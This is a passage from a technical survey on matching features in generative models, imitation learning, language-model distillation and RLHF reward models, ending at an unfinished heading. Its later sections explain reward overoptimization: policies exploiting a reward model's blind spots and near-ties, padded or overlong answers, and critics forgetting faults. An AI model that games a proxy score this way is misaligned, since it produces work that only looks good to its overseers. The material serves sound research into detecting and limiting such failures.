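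The adaptive network worked best when it started as a copy of Inception, whose fixed features Gao and colleagues had shown how to fool. They argue that the weakness comes from keeping the network fixed, not from its design. Starting from SigLIP or MAE helped less, with held-out scores of about 7.4. An Inception network with random initial weights scored 7.63.

To test the argument, they added the same extra copy of Inception but kept it frozen. FID worsened to 1.62 and the six-network score to 11.02, but the held-out score hardly changed, from 8.45 to 8.71. The averages imply that nearly all the damage was to SigLIP and MAE, whose mean ratio rose from about 3.6 to about 19.5. The frozen copy pushed the generator further towards matching Inception, even where that worsened its match to the other two networks. The test therefore shows that extra weight on Inception is harmful, but it provides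 little evidence about adding a different kind of frozen network.

Training for longer also gave an odd result. Fréchet hacking would lower FID and worsen other scores, but FID itself got worse even though Inception was one of the training networks, so something else must have gone wrong in that run.

### Directions that dominate the distance

A single number does not show which differences a generator gains most by correcting. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, published in October, found a way to split it up. The Fréchet distance is the average squared distance that points must travel when the cheapest possible map $T$ turns one bell-shaped distribution into the other. By Pythagoras's theorem, a squared distance is the sum of its squares along perpendicular directions. For a direction $w$ of length one, Lee and Kim therefore define

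$$\mathrm{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(w^{\top}(x - T(x))\big)^2\big],$$

where $x$ follows the bell-shaped distribution fitted to the real features. Over any full set of perpendicular directions, these values add up to the whole distance.

Suppose two uncorrelated features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on real images, but on generated images the first has mean 3 and the second has standard deviation 2. The first contributes $3^2 = 9$ to the distance and the second contributes $(2-1)^2 = 1$, so the first feature accounts for 90% of the total.

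Real scores can be nearly as lopsided. Lee and Kim compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. One of the 2,048 perpendicular directions accounted for 24% of FID. They interpreted this direction using a list of 24 photographic concepts and found that it mostly reflected simplicity of composition. The photographs were more cluttered than the generated images, which tended to show a single clean subject.

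This explains why FID on COCO gets worse when Stable Diffusion takes more steps to make each image, even though ImageReward, a model of human preferences, rates the images higher. About two-thirds of the increase in FID lay along that one direction, because extra steps made the compositions simpler still. When the target was photographs of faces, extra steps lowered FID, although they changed the generated images in a similar way.

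The label is only approximate. A direction that Lee and Kim built from the concept of simplicity alone accounted for 11% of FID and about 40% of the increase.

An obvious omission can also add very little to the distance. Lee and Kim used a version of FID for proteins to examine a generator of protein structures. The generator left beta sheets, one of the two main building blocks of proteins, out of 58% of its structures. Yet the direction that separates beta sheets from alpha helices, the other building block, accounted for only 5.5% of the distance. Another direction, which reflected how regular and idealized the structures were, accounted for 66%. A generator trained on this distance would gain far more by making its proteins less regular than by restoring the missing sheets.

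Video scores have a similar problem with flicker. The usual score, Fréchet Video Distance, takes its features from I3D, a network trained to recognize actions. Lee and Kim repeated a test that Ge and colleagues designed in 2024. They distorted real clips by applying either the same distortion to every frame or a new one of equal strength to each frame, which makes the clip flicker. They ran the test with I3D and with VideoMAE-v2, a network that first learns from unlabeled video. The table gives the results for motion blur.

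| Features | Distance of flickering clips relative to steady ones, mildest blur | Same, harshest blur | Share of the distance along the main flicker direction, medium blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 1.41 | 1.07 | 2% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 3.56 | 2.77 | 47% |

With I3D and the harshest blur, flicker added only 7% to the distance, so training a video generator on that score would do little to remove flicker. VideoMAE-v2 penalizes flicker much more heavily, but flicker and blur are only two of many possible faults. When Lee and Kim tested a real video generator, the ten main directions for blurred or warped frames and the ten for flicker together accounted for only 18% to 38% of the distance between its clips and real ones.

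Splitting the distance this way shows how much each difference the score detects adds to the penalty, but it cannot show which differences the score misses.

### Fixed, adaptive and held-out features compared

Yang et al. and Gao et al. trained the largest version of JiT from the same starting point for the same number of steps, so their results can be compared fairly directly. The held-out score is again the average for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP.

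| JiT-H | FID | Six-network score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 50 steps | 1.97 | 7.66 | 9.07 |
| One step, trained on Inception | 0.72 | 10.18 | 8.92 |
| One step, trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.75 | 2.65 | 4.44 |
| One step, with adaptive features as well | 0.72 | 1.80 | 2.93 |
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding two different fixed networks halved the held-out score, and adding adaptive features cut it by a further third. For the largest pMF, the two extra networks lowered the score from 4.82 to 2.69, and adaptive features lowered it only to 2.50. On this evidence, a more varied set of fixed features helps most. But Gao and colleagues tested adaptive features only in addition to all three fixed networks, after the easiest improvements had already been made, so their effect with Inception alone is unknown.

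FID is not useful for choosing between these generators. The three versions trained with FD-loss have FIDs between 0.72 and 0.75, while their held-out scores range from 2.93 to 8.92.

A held-out score can show when to stop training or which version of a generator to keep, but it does not improve the generator. The result depends on which networks the score uses. For JiT-H trained on Inception alone, the held-out score was slightly better than the original's. However, SigLIP and MAE were not used in that training either, and the average over all five unused networks worsened from 8.95 to 12.13. A check with only ConvNeXt and CLIP would have missed the problem, because both ratios improved.

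Held-out networks also lose some of their independence once researchers use them to make choices. Gao and colleagues compared several weights for the adaptive term and reported the held-out score for each. The weight they used for JiT, 0.10, had the best result. This choice affected only the size of the gain, because every weight they tried beat FD-loss alone.

Adaptive features have different gaps. They can expose only faults that the network learns to detect while training in small steps from its starting point. Once the generator has corrected a fault and the features have changed, only the fixed networks discourage the fault from returning. Adaptive features also penalize copying of the training set no more than fixed ones do. Gao and colleagues did not ask people to compare the images, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a viewer would notice.

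One test that does not depend on features is to use the generated images as training data for another task. *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* applied FD-loss to generators of liver scans, then added the generated scans to the training data for a program that outlines tumors. The table gives the program's accuracy on real patients as a Dice score, which measures how much the predicted and true outlines overlap.

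| Features used for FD-loss | Tumor Dice score, first dataset | Tumor Dice score, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary generated scans) | 46.9% | 60.9% |
| Inception | 44.5% | 55.8% |
| RadInceptionV3, trained on medical scans | 47.2% | 52.4% |
| BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical images and text | 47.7% | 62.9% |
| MedDINOv3, trained on abdominal CT scans | 52.3% | 64.5% |

Training on a fixed score made the scans more useful when the features were suitable, but less useful when they came from Inception. RadInceptionV3 gave the worst result of all on the second dataset, so medical training data did not guarantee good features. Matching only the means of the MedDINOv3 features, without the covariances, lowered the score on the first dataset to 27.3%, far below that of ordinary generated scans. The gains from MedDINOv3 are probably slightly overstated, because the study compared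 all four networks on the same patients it used for the final results.

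## Imitating behavior and text by matching features

FD-loss made generated liver scans more useful with one set of features and less useful with another, and only the final test showed which set helped. In imitation learning, where a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations, a short proof shows that matching certain features is enough if the expert's goal is a weighted sum of them. A learner whose average feature values match the expert's then does almost as well as the expert.

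### The apprenticeship learning bound

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the proof. An agent moves through states $s_0, s_1, \dots$ and chooses its actions by a rule called a policy. Each state has a list of $k$ features $\phi(s)$, all between 0 and 1, and gives the reward $R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$. The learner knows the features, but it knows only that the weight vector $w$ has length at most 1.

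The value $V(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is its expected total reward, where each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, for some $\gamma$ below 1. Write $\mu(\pi)$ for the expected totals of the features, discounted in the same way, and $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy. If $\lVert\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\rVert \le \epsilon$, then

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t)\Big] = w\cdot\mu(\pi),$$

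$$|V(\pi)-V(\pi_E)| = |w\cdot(\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E))| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\rVert \le \epsilon.$$

The strongest argument for feature matching is that the learner doesn't need to work out what the expert wants, because the bound holds for every allowed $w$. The distance between feature averages is an IPM whose functions are the possible rewards, so it equals the most value the learner could lose relative to the expert.

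Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which predates GANs by ten years, finds a matching policy through a process that resembles GAN training. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert outscores all the learner's policies so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the learner's policies. Once the margin falls below $\epsilon$, some random mixture of these policies matches the expert's feature totals to within $\epsilon$.

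The number of demonstrations the proof requires depends on the number of features, not the number of states. In a grid of 16,384 cells with 64 features, the learner came close to the expert after a few demonstrations, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more.

Abbeel and Ng also taught a simulated car five driving styles from two-minute demonstrations. In one, the demonstrator tried to hit as many cars as possible and was in a collision 11.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the learned policy. The 15 features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. None recorded lane changes, although Abbeel and Ng list "not changing lanes too often" among the things drivers care about. A car that spends half its time in each of two lanes can have the same lane averages whether it switches once or every few seconds.

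### A reward that depends on an omitted feature

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an example in which the guarantee fails completely. Five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An agent starts in a random cell and must move left or right at every step. The learner's only feature is whether the agent is in the middle cell.

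The expert heads right and then alternates between the two best cells. A learner that heads left and alternates between the two worst cells passes through the middle as often as the expert does. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the results are as follows.

| Policy | Discounted visits to the middle cell | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, heads right | 0.542 | 6.2 |
| Mirror image, heads left | 0.542 | −6.2 |

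The learner matches its feature exactly, so $\epsilon = 0$, but it may have learned the worst available policy instead of the best, and more demonstrations would not help.

Abbeel and Ng cover rewards that the features capture only approximately. If the part of the reward outside the features never exceeds $\eta$ in size, the extra loss is at most $2\eta/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is useful when $\eta$ is small, but here $\eta$ is 1 and the bound is 20, the largest possible difference in value between any two policies with rewards between −1 and 1.

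Haug and colleagues measure the danger by the teaching risk, which is the length of the part of $w$ that lies in directions the learner cannot observe, with $w$ scaled to length 1. The teaching risk ranges from 0 to 1 and is 1 in this example. If the learner matches all the features it can observe, its loss is at most the teaching risk times the distance between the full feature totals, which include the features it cannot observe.

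An expert who knows about the missing features may do better by demonstrating a mediocre policy. If the expert goes to the middle and alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the value is only 2.1, but its mirror image scores −2.1 instead of −6.2. Giving the learner another feature is the more direct remedy. An expert who doesn't know what the learner is missing can't use either remedy. The loss can also grow if improving the observed features takes effort away from the omitted one.

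### Learned critics for imitation

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) replaced the fixed list of features with a discriminator that estimates whether a pair of a state and an action came from the learner or the expert. The discriminator's output serves as a penalty, and reinforcement learning adjusts the learner's policy to raise the probability of actions that led to a lower total penalty. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy, as in a GAN.

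With an ideal discriminator, the learner minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its own distribution of state–action pairs and the expert's. Only one policy produces a given distribution, so a perfect match reproduces the expert's policy and earns the same value under any reward that depends on states and actions. The guarantee now depends on the discriminator receiving the relevant information and learning to use it, rather than on a person choosing the right features.

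Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. They trained experts on each task's true cost function and gave the learners varying numbers of demonstrations, each about 50 state–action pairs long. Matching a fixed list of features mostly came close to the expert on the simplest tasks, but did consistently worse than random actions on the four-legged Ant robot. The adversarial learner almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance on the harder tasks. It matched the expert on the humanoid, where copying actions by supervised learning never exceeded 60% of expert performance. Supervised learning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, moving a robot arm to a target.

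*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) treats these methods as versions of one game in which the learner tries to reduce an integral probability metric (IPM) between its behavior and the expert's. If the critic's class contains the true reward and the average difference per step is at most $\epsilon$, the learner's total reward over $T$ steps falls short of the expert's by at most an amount proportional to $\epsilon T$.

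That result requires the critic to examine states that the learner reaches. Supervised copying compares actions only in the expert's states, and its loss can grow as $\epsilon T^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the average difference per step and $T$ is the number of steps. Suppose an expert walks past a cliff at the first of 100 steps, and the learner steps off with probability 0.1. In the expert's states, the learner's actions differ only at that step, so the average difference is 0.001. But a learner that falls loses one point at every remaining step, so the expected loss is about 10. About 10% of the states that a critic examines in the learner's own runs are at the bottom of the cliff.

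The critic's functions matter even when it examines the right states. Swamy and colleagues simulated a drone learning from an expert that avoided trees by swerving either left or right. A learner that matched the expert's average steering flew straight ahead and hit a tree. When the critic's functions rewarded swerving in either direction, the learner got through the forest.

### Energy-based fine-tuning of language models

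Language models usually learn by the supervised method. During training, the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) of a real text from the tokens before it. When it generates text, it predicts from its own earlier output, so an early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything it trained on, as in the cliff problem.

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, respond with energy-based fine-tuning, which compares the features of the model's own continuations with those of real ones. The features come from a frozen copy of the model. For each text, the method records the copy's activity at the last token, in layers a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the network, and joins the three lists into one. Given a context $c$ with a real continuation $y$, the loss is

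$$\big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{\hat y}[\phi(c,\hat y)] - \phi(c,y)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat y$ is a continuation from the model being trained. Even a perfect model has a positive loss, because a single real continuation differs from the average of all possible ones. That excess doesn't depend on the model, so minimizing this loss still matches the averages.

Text is discrete, so gradients cannot pass through it as they do through images. Instead, the model samples $n$ continuations and gives each one the reward

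$$r_j = 2\,\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(y) - \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i\ne j}\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(\hat y_i).$$

The reward's first term favors continuations that resemble the real one, and its second penalizes those that resemble the model's other samples. The update then raises the probability of continuations with above-average rewards.

The second term, a penalty, makes this matching rather than maximizing. Suppose a context has two possible continuations with features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the first appears 60% of the time in real text. Without the penalty, their average rewards are 1.2 and 0.8, so training pushes the model to produce the first every time. If the model produces the first with probability $p$, the penalty changes the rewards to $1.2 - 2p$ and $0.8 - 2(1-p)$. These are equal at $p = 0.6$, the proportion in real text.

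Jelassi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100,000 programming questions with solutions, and a 1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 pairs of translated sentences. They sampled continuations of only eight tokens, rescaled the features by whitening, and in some runs added a small amount of token-prediction loss. They compared this method with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewarded translations that shared wording with a reference and code that passed all its unit tests. The table gives each method's best results.

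| Training | Programs correct, one attempt | Correct in at least one of 16 attempts | Prediction loss on real solutions | Feature-matching loss | Translation quality (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 | 0.644 |
| Supervised | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 | 0.717 |
| Verifiable rewards | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 | 0.697 |
| Supervised, then verifiable rewards | 52.4% | 74.9% | 0.389 | 0.402 | 0.724 |
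| Energy-based | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 | 0.725 |
| Supervised, then energy-based | 53.4% | 75.6% | 0.190 | 0.255 | 0.734 |

Energy-based fine-tuning clearly beat supervised training on code and did about as well as verifiable rewards, without running any tests on the code. Energy-based fine-tuning and verifiable rewards are closer than the first column makes them look. When answers were sampled randomly instead of taking the most likely one, supervised training followed by verifiable rewards solved 52.9% of problems in one attempt, and energy-based fine-tuning solved 51.0%. Energy-based fine-tuning also works where no automatic check exists. On raw code from the web, it produced correct programs 54.8% of the time, compared with 50.4% for supervised training.

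A lower feature-matching loss is unsurprising, since the method minimizes it. The lower prediction loss is better evidence, because the method beat supervised training on that measure even without the token-prediction term. The improvement in feature matching also held for continuations much longer than eight tokens.

Jelassi and colleagues note that if the features are rich enough, matching their averages makes the model's distribution identical to the real one, and they hypothesize that their features come close to meeting this condition. The features can't meet it exactly, because the three layers supply only about 4,600 averages, while a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens allows more than $10^{41}$ eight-token continuations. In practice, the model starts from a good approximation and uses the same weights for every context. This rules out most of the distributions that share those averages,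 but it doesn't show which faults remain.

Changing the features had surprisingly little effect. Features from a model almost five times larger gave similar results, and features from a network with random weights gave only modestly worse ones. (Ravuri and colleagues got poor images with random features, but their generators did not start from a trained model.) Removing the whitening hurt the results much more.

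### Training a student to pass as its teacher

Companies often offer their best models only through an interface that returns text. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train a smaller "student" model on such text with a method they call generative adversarial distillation. A critic $D$ gives a score to each answer and learns to score the teacher's answer $y$ above the student's answer $\hat y$ to the same prompt, by minimizing

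$$-\log\sigma\big(D(y) - D(\hat y)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reward models trained on human preferences use the same loss, with the preferred answer in place of the teacher's. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and reinforcement learning makes those with above-average scores more likely. The critic then trains on the student's new answers.

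The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, answered about 200,000 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations. Five students trained on these answers, first with ordinary supervised training and then against the critic. To evaluate a student, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each of 500 new prompts and graded both answers from 1 to 10. The student's score is its percentage of the combined grade, so 50 means it did as well as GPT-4o.

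| Model | Score before training | Score, supervised | Score, adversarial | Tokens per answer, supervised | Tokens per answer, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
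| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

The teacher scored 51.7, so the largest student slightly outscored the model it was imitating. Human judges also preferred the adversarial students, which won more than half of nearly all comparisons and lost fewer than 30%.

Answer length complicates this result. The teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens, which the supervised students matched almost exactly, while the adversarial students wrote 13% to 33% more. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, so longer answers may have gained points for their length. A critic that only counted tokens could also distinguish the adversarial students' answers from the teacher's better than chance, so adversarial training had left an easily detectable difference. Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o's scores to choose which saved version of each student to report, so GPT-4o was not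 a fully held-out critic.

A fixed critic did far worse. Ye and colleagues gave a student one round of supervised training, trained a critic for two rounds to separate the student's answers from the teacher's, and then froze the critic. After about 300 steps of training against it, the student wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. The only student answers the critic had trained on came from the early student, so it had not learned to give low scores to answers four times too long. Training with an adaptive critic did not break down this way in more than a thousand steps.

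Pairing the smallest Qwen student with a larger critic, of 7 billion parameters, lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to an imbalance between the two networks, which fits the earlier evidence that a critic's capacity matters less than what it learns during training.

Separating teacher from student is also a different task from ranking the student's answers. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* that, for a given average score, the critic's loss is lowest when all the student's answers to a prompt receive the same score. For example, if the teacher's answer scores 2, the loss is 0.127 when two student answers both score 0, and 0.181 when they score 1 and −1. But the student learns only from differences among its own scores, so if the critic gives a careful answer and a careless one the same low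 score, the student doesn't learn to prefer the careful one.

In a training run of 1,500 steps, about 8.5% of prompts produced groups of answers whose scores had a spread below 15% of the overall spread at that step. This share stayed about the same throughout. The algorithm divides each group's scores by their spread, so in these groups it magnifies small differences, including noise. Cui and colleagues added a loss that pulls each group's scores toward a standard spread, which reduced the share to below 2% and improved the students. But the loss also spreads out the scores of equally good answers, so a wide spread does not show that the ranking is meaningful.

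### Forgetting in adaptive critics

An adaptive critic trained only on the student's latest answers may stop penalizing a fault once the student stops producing it. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, analyze this possibility for the same kind of critic. If $\tau(y)$ is the probability that the teacher gives answer $y$, and $q(y)$ is its probability among the student answers used to train the critic, the ideal critic's score is

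$$D^*(y) = \log\frac{\tau(y)}{q(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

The score therefore measures how much more common an answer is in the teacher's output than in a particular set of student answers. Changing that set changes the reward, even if the teacher, the prompt and the answer stay the same.

Ma and colleagues illustrate forgetting with a student that can give a correct answer, an invented fact or an unhelpful refusal. The probabilities below are made up to show the size of the effect. The student used to invent facts often but now almost always answers correctly or refuses.

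| Answer | Teacher | Student earlier | Student now | Score, current answers only | Score, half earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Invented fact | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.001 | 3.00 | −2.31 |
| Refusal | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.499 | −1.83 | −1.32 |

Using only the student's current answers gives invented facts the highest score, because the student now produces them less often than the teacher does. Training would push their rate back up to 2%, which is right if the aim is to copy the teacher, including its errors. Including earlier answers keeps the score for invented facts low.

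If the teacher never invented facts, the ideal critic would give invented facts an infinitely low score, however rarely the student produced them. But a real critic learns from samples, so once no sample contains an invented fact, nothing in the loss keeps the score for invented facts low, and later updates can raise it by accident.

To prevent this, Ma and colleagues keep a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons between teacher and student answers, and draw half of each of the critic's training batches from it. The student still learns only from its new answers. They trained two students, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, three times each with the pool and three times without, using the same amount of critic training. Three other language models judged the answers to four sets of prompts. The pool raised the average score across the four sets by 1.0 to 2.0 points,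 depending on the student and the judge. Scores rose for all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, but the combinations share prompts and answers, so they aren't independent tests.

The critic also became steadier. In one run of 748 updates, the researchers measured how often the critic scored the teacher's answer above the student's latest answer.

| Critic's training data | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Lowest accuracy | Times below 50% |
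|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current answers only | 89.4% | 8.7 points | 41.4% | 6 |
| With the pool | 90.3% | 6.8 points | 46.1% | 1 |

An average accuracy near 90% means that neither student came close to passing as its teacher for most of training. One critic's steadier accuracy doesn't show that it forgot less, because each critic faced a different student.

Ma and colleagues therefore had both final critics rank the same answers, eight for each of 128 prompts, which the student wrote before adversarial training began. The average correlation between the critics' rankings was 0.80, so the pool seems to have changed the reward. But this compares only one pair of critics, and two critics trained in the same way might disagree as much. A direct test of forgetting would collect an early student's faulty answers, label the faults, and check whether later critics score them higher. These 1,024 answers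 could have been used for that test, but Ma and colleagues report only how well the two rankings agree.

The pool also holds only about 16 steps' worth of comparisons, so it no longer contains examples of a fault that disappeared 20 steps ago. It may help more by smoothing out sudden changes in the student than by preserving examples of old faults. Swamy and colleagues had earlier built an imitation learner whose critic keeps every past attempt. It outperformed Ho and Ermon's method on simulated robots and avoided the collapse of a similar learner whose critic never changes. The critics differed in other ways too, so keeping past attempts may not explain the results.

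### Properties of the text that no test measured

The tests of these language models measured how good answers looked to a judge, whether code passed its unit tests, and how closely translations matched reference translations. None of the tests checked factual claims against evidence. The judges' instructions for adversarial distillation mention accuracy, but GPT-4o compared each answer with one of its own, so an error in both answers could easily go unnoticed.

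Unit tests do not show whether code is secure or easy to maintain. No experiment searched for passages copied from the training data, although Ye and colleagues compared short word sequences in the students' answers with the teacher's answers to the same test prompts. None of the experiments tested whether a student still refused dangerous requests or admitted uncertainty as its teacher did.

The judges also graded each answer separately, so they could not detect a fault that appears only across many answers, such as a student recommending the same three books to everyone, even though each answer may be good. Ye and colleagues had reason to look for this fault because of a toy experiment in which the teacher's outputs formed several clusters and the student could produce only a single bell curve. Supervised training spread the student over all the clusters, while adversarial training concentrated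 it on those within reach. They consider this an advantage for a small model, which may do better to leave out some kinds of answer than to do all of them badly. One test of energy-based fine-tuning did depend on variety, since 16 attempts at a program help only if they differ. But that test rewards variety only when it leads to a correct program, and gives no credit for a second correct solution.

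## Reward models that judge language model outputs

In the distillation experiment with a frozen critic, the student's answers grew to about four times the length of the teacher's. Chatbot training usually uses a similarly fixed critic. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's preferences between answers, then train the chatbot to raise that model's score.

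### From preferences to a score

Raters read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model $r$ gives each answer a number, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

$$\Pr(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big).$$

An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen, and a three-point lead raises the chance to 95%. Fitting minimizes $-\log\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$ over all the pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ is the other answer. Adversarial distillation uses the same loss.

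Most reward models are language models with a new last layer that outputs a single number. This score is a weighted sum, $r(y) = w\cdot h(y)$, of the features $h(y)$ that feed into that layer. The reward model can miss a fault for two reasons. If a sound answer and a faulty one have the same features, they get the same score whatever $w$ is, and the network needs better features or more information. If their features differ but $w$ gives the faulty answer an equal or higher score, new weights are enough.

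### The penalized optimum

Training starts from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a language model that has already learned to follow instructions from examples. It looks for a new distribution of answers $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over the new model's answers, so both terms fit into one average:

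$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The expression under the fraction line becomes a probability distribution once we divide it by its sum over all answers, $Z$. Call that distribution $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

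Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. One is correct, one contains a subtle error that the reward model misses, and one is padded with impressive but useless detail that the reward model overrates.

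| | Correct | Subtly wrong | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference probability | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Optimum, $\beta = 1$ | 51.2% | 25.6% | 23.2% |
| Optimum, $\beta = 0.5$ | 36.6% | 18.3% | 45.1% |
| Optimum, $\beta = 0.25$ | 9.4% | 4.7% | 85.8% |
| Optimum, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.03% | 0.01% | 99.96% |

As $\beta$ shrinks, nearly all the probability moves to the answer with the highest score. The correct answer stays exactly twice as likely as the subtly wrong one throughout. For any two answers,

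$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta},$$

so equal scores leave the reference odds alone. A true blind spot of the reward model therefore does no new damage at the optimum, but training does nothing to correct the fault either. Only the penalty holds the odds in place. Without it, every mixture of equally scored answers would do equally well.

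Near-ties are more dangerous than ties. If the reward model scores the wrong answer 0.1 higher than the right one, setting $\beta = 0.02$ multiplies the wrong answer's odds by $e^5$, or about 148.

The penalty is limited because it compares the probabilities of words rather than their meanings. In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that "Hi there" is closer in wording to "Hit there" than to "Good morning to you". They add a second drift penalty, which uses GAN-style discriminators trained to distinguish the new model's internal features from the reference model's. Adding this penalty to existing methods improved results on a standard chatbot test, but it misses changes in behavior that leave those features unchanged.

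### How the true score rises and then falls

In the table, the chance of a correct answer falls steadily as $\beta$ shrinks, but in practice, training against a reward model usually helps at first and does harm only later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured both the improvement and the decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people grade answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labeled by the gold model. They then optimized a language model against each of these proxies and tracked the proxy score and the gold score.

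They optimized in two ways. Best-of-$n$ draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at its starting level by twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and is back at its starting level at $e$ times that distance. The proxy score kept climbing in both cases.

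Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed and softened the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. The size of the language model made little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

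The drift penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model but did not change the gold score at that distance, so it had the same effect on true quality as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers with a proxy score of 4 then have an average gold score of 2. Selecting for higher proxy scores raises the average gold score by only half as much, but never lowers it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will have learned to reward length, even past the point where length helps. They compare this to a proxy that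 leaves out relevant features, but in the length example the proxy includes the feature and gives it the wrong weight outside the range of the data.

In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, the forum post that announced the paper, leogao lists three gaps in RLHF. The reward model may be less valid on new kinds of answer, it may not capture its training data perfectly, and the data may reflect what looks good to raters rather than what they want. The experiment covers only the first two gaps, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition.

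### More recent curves

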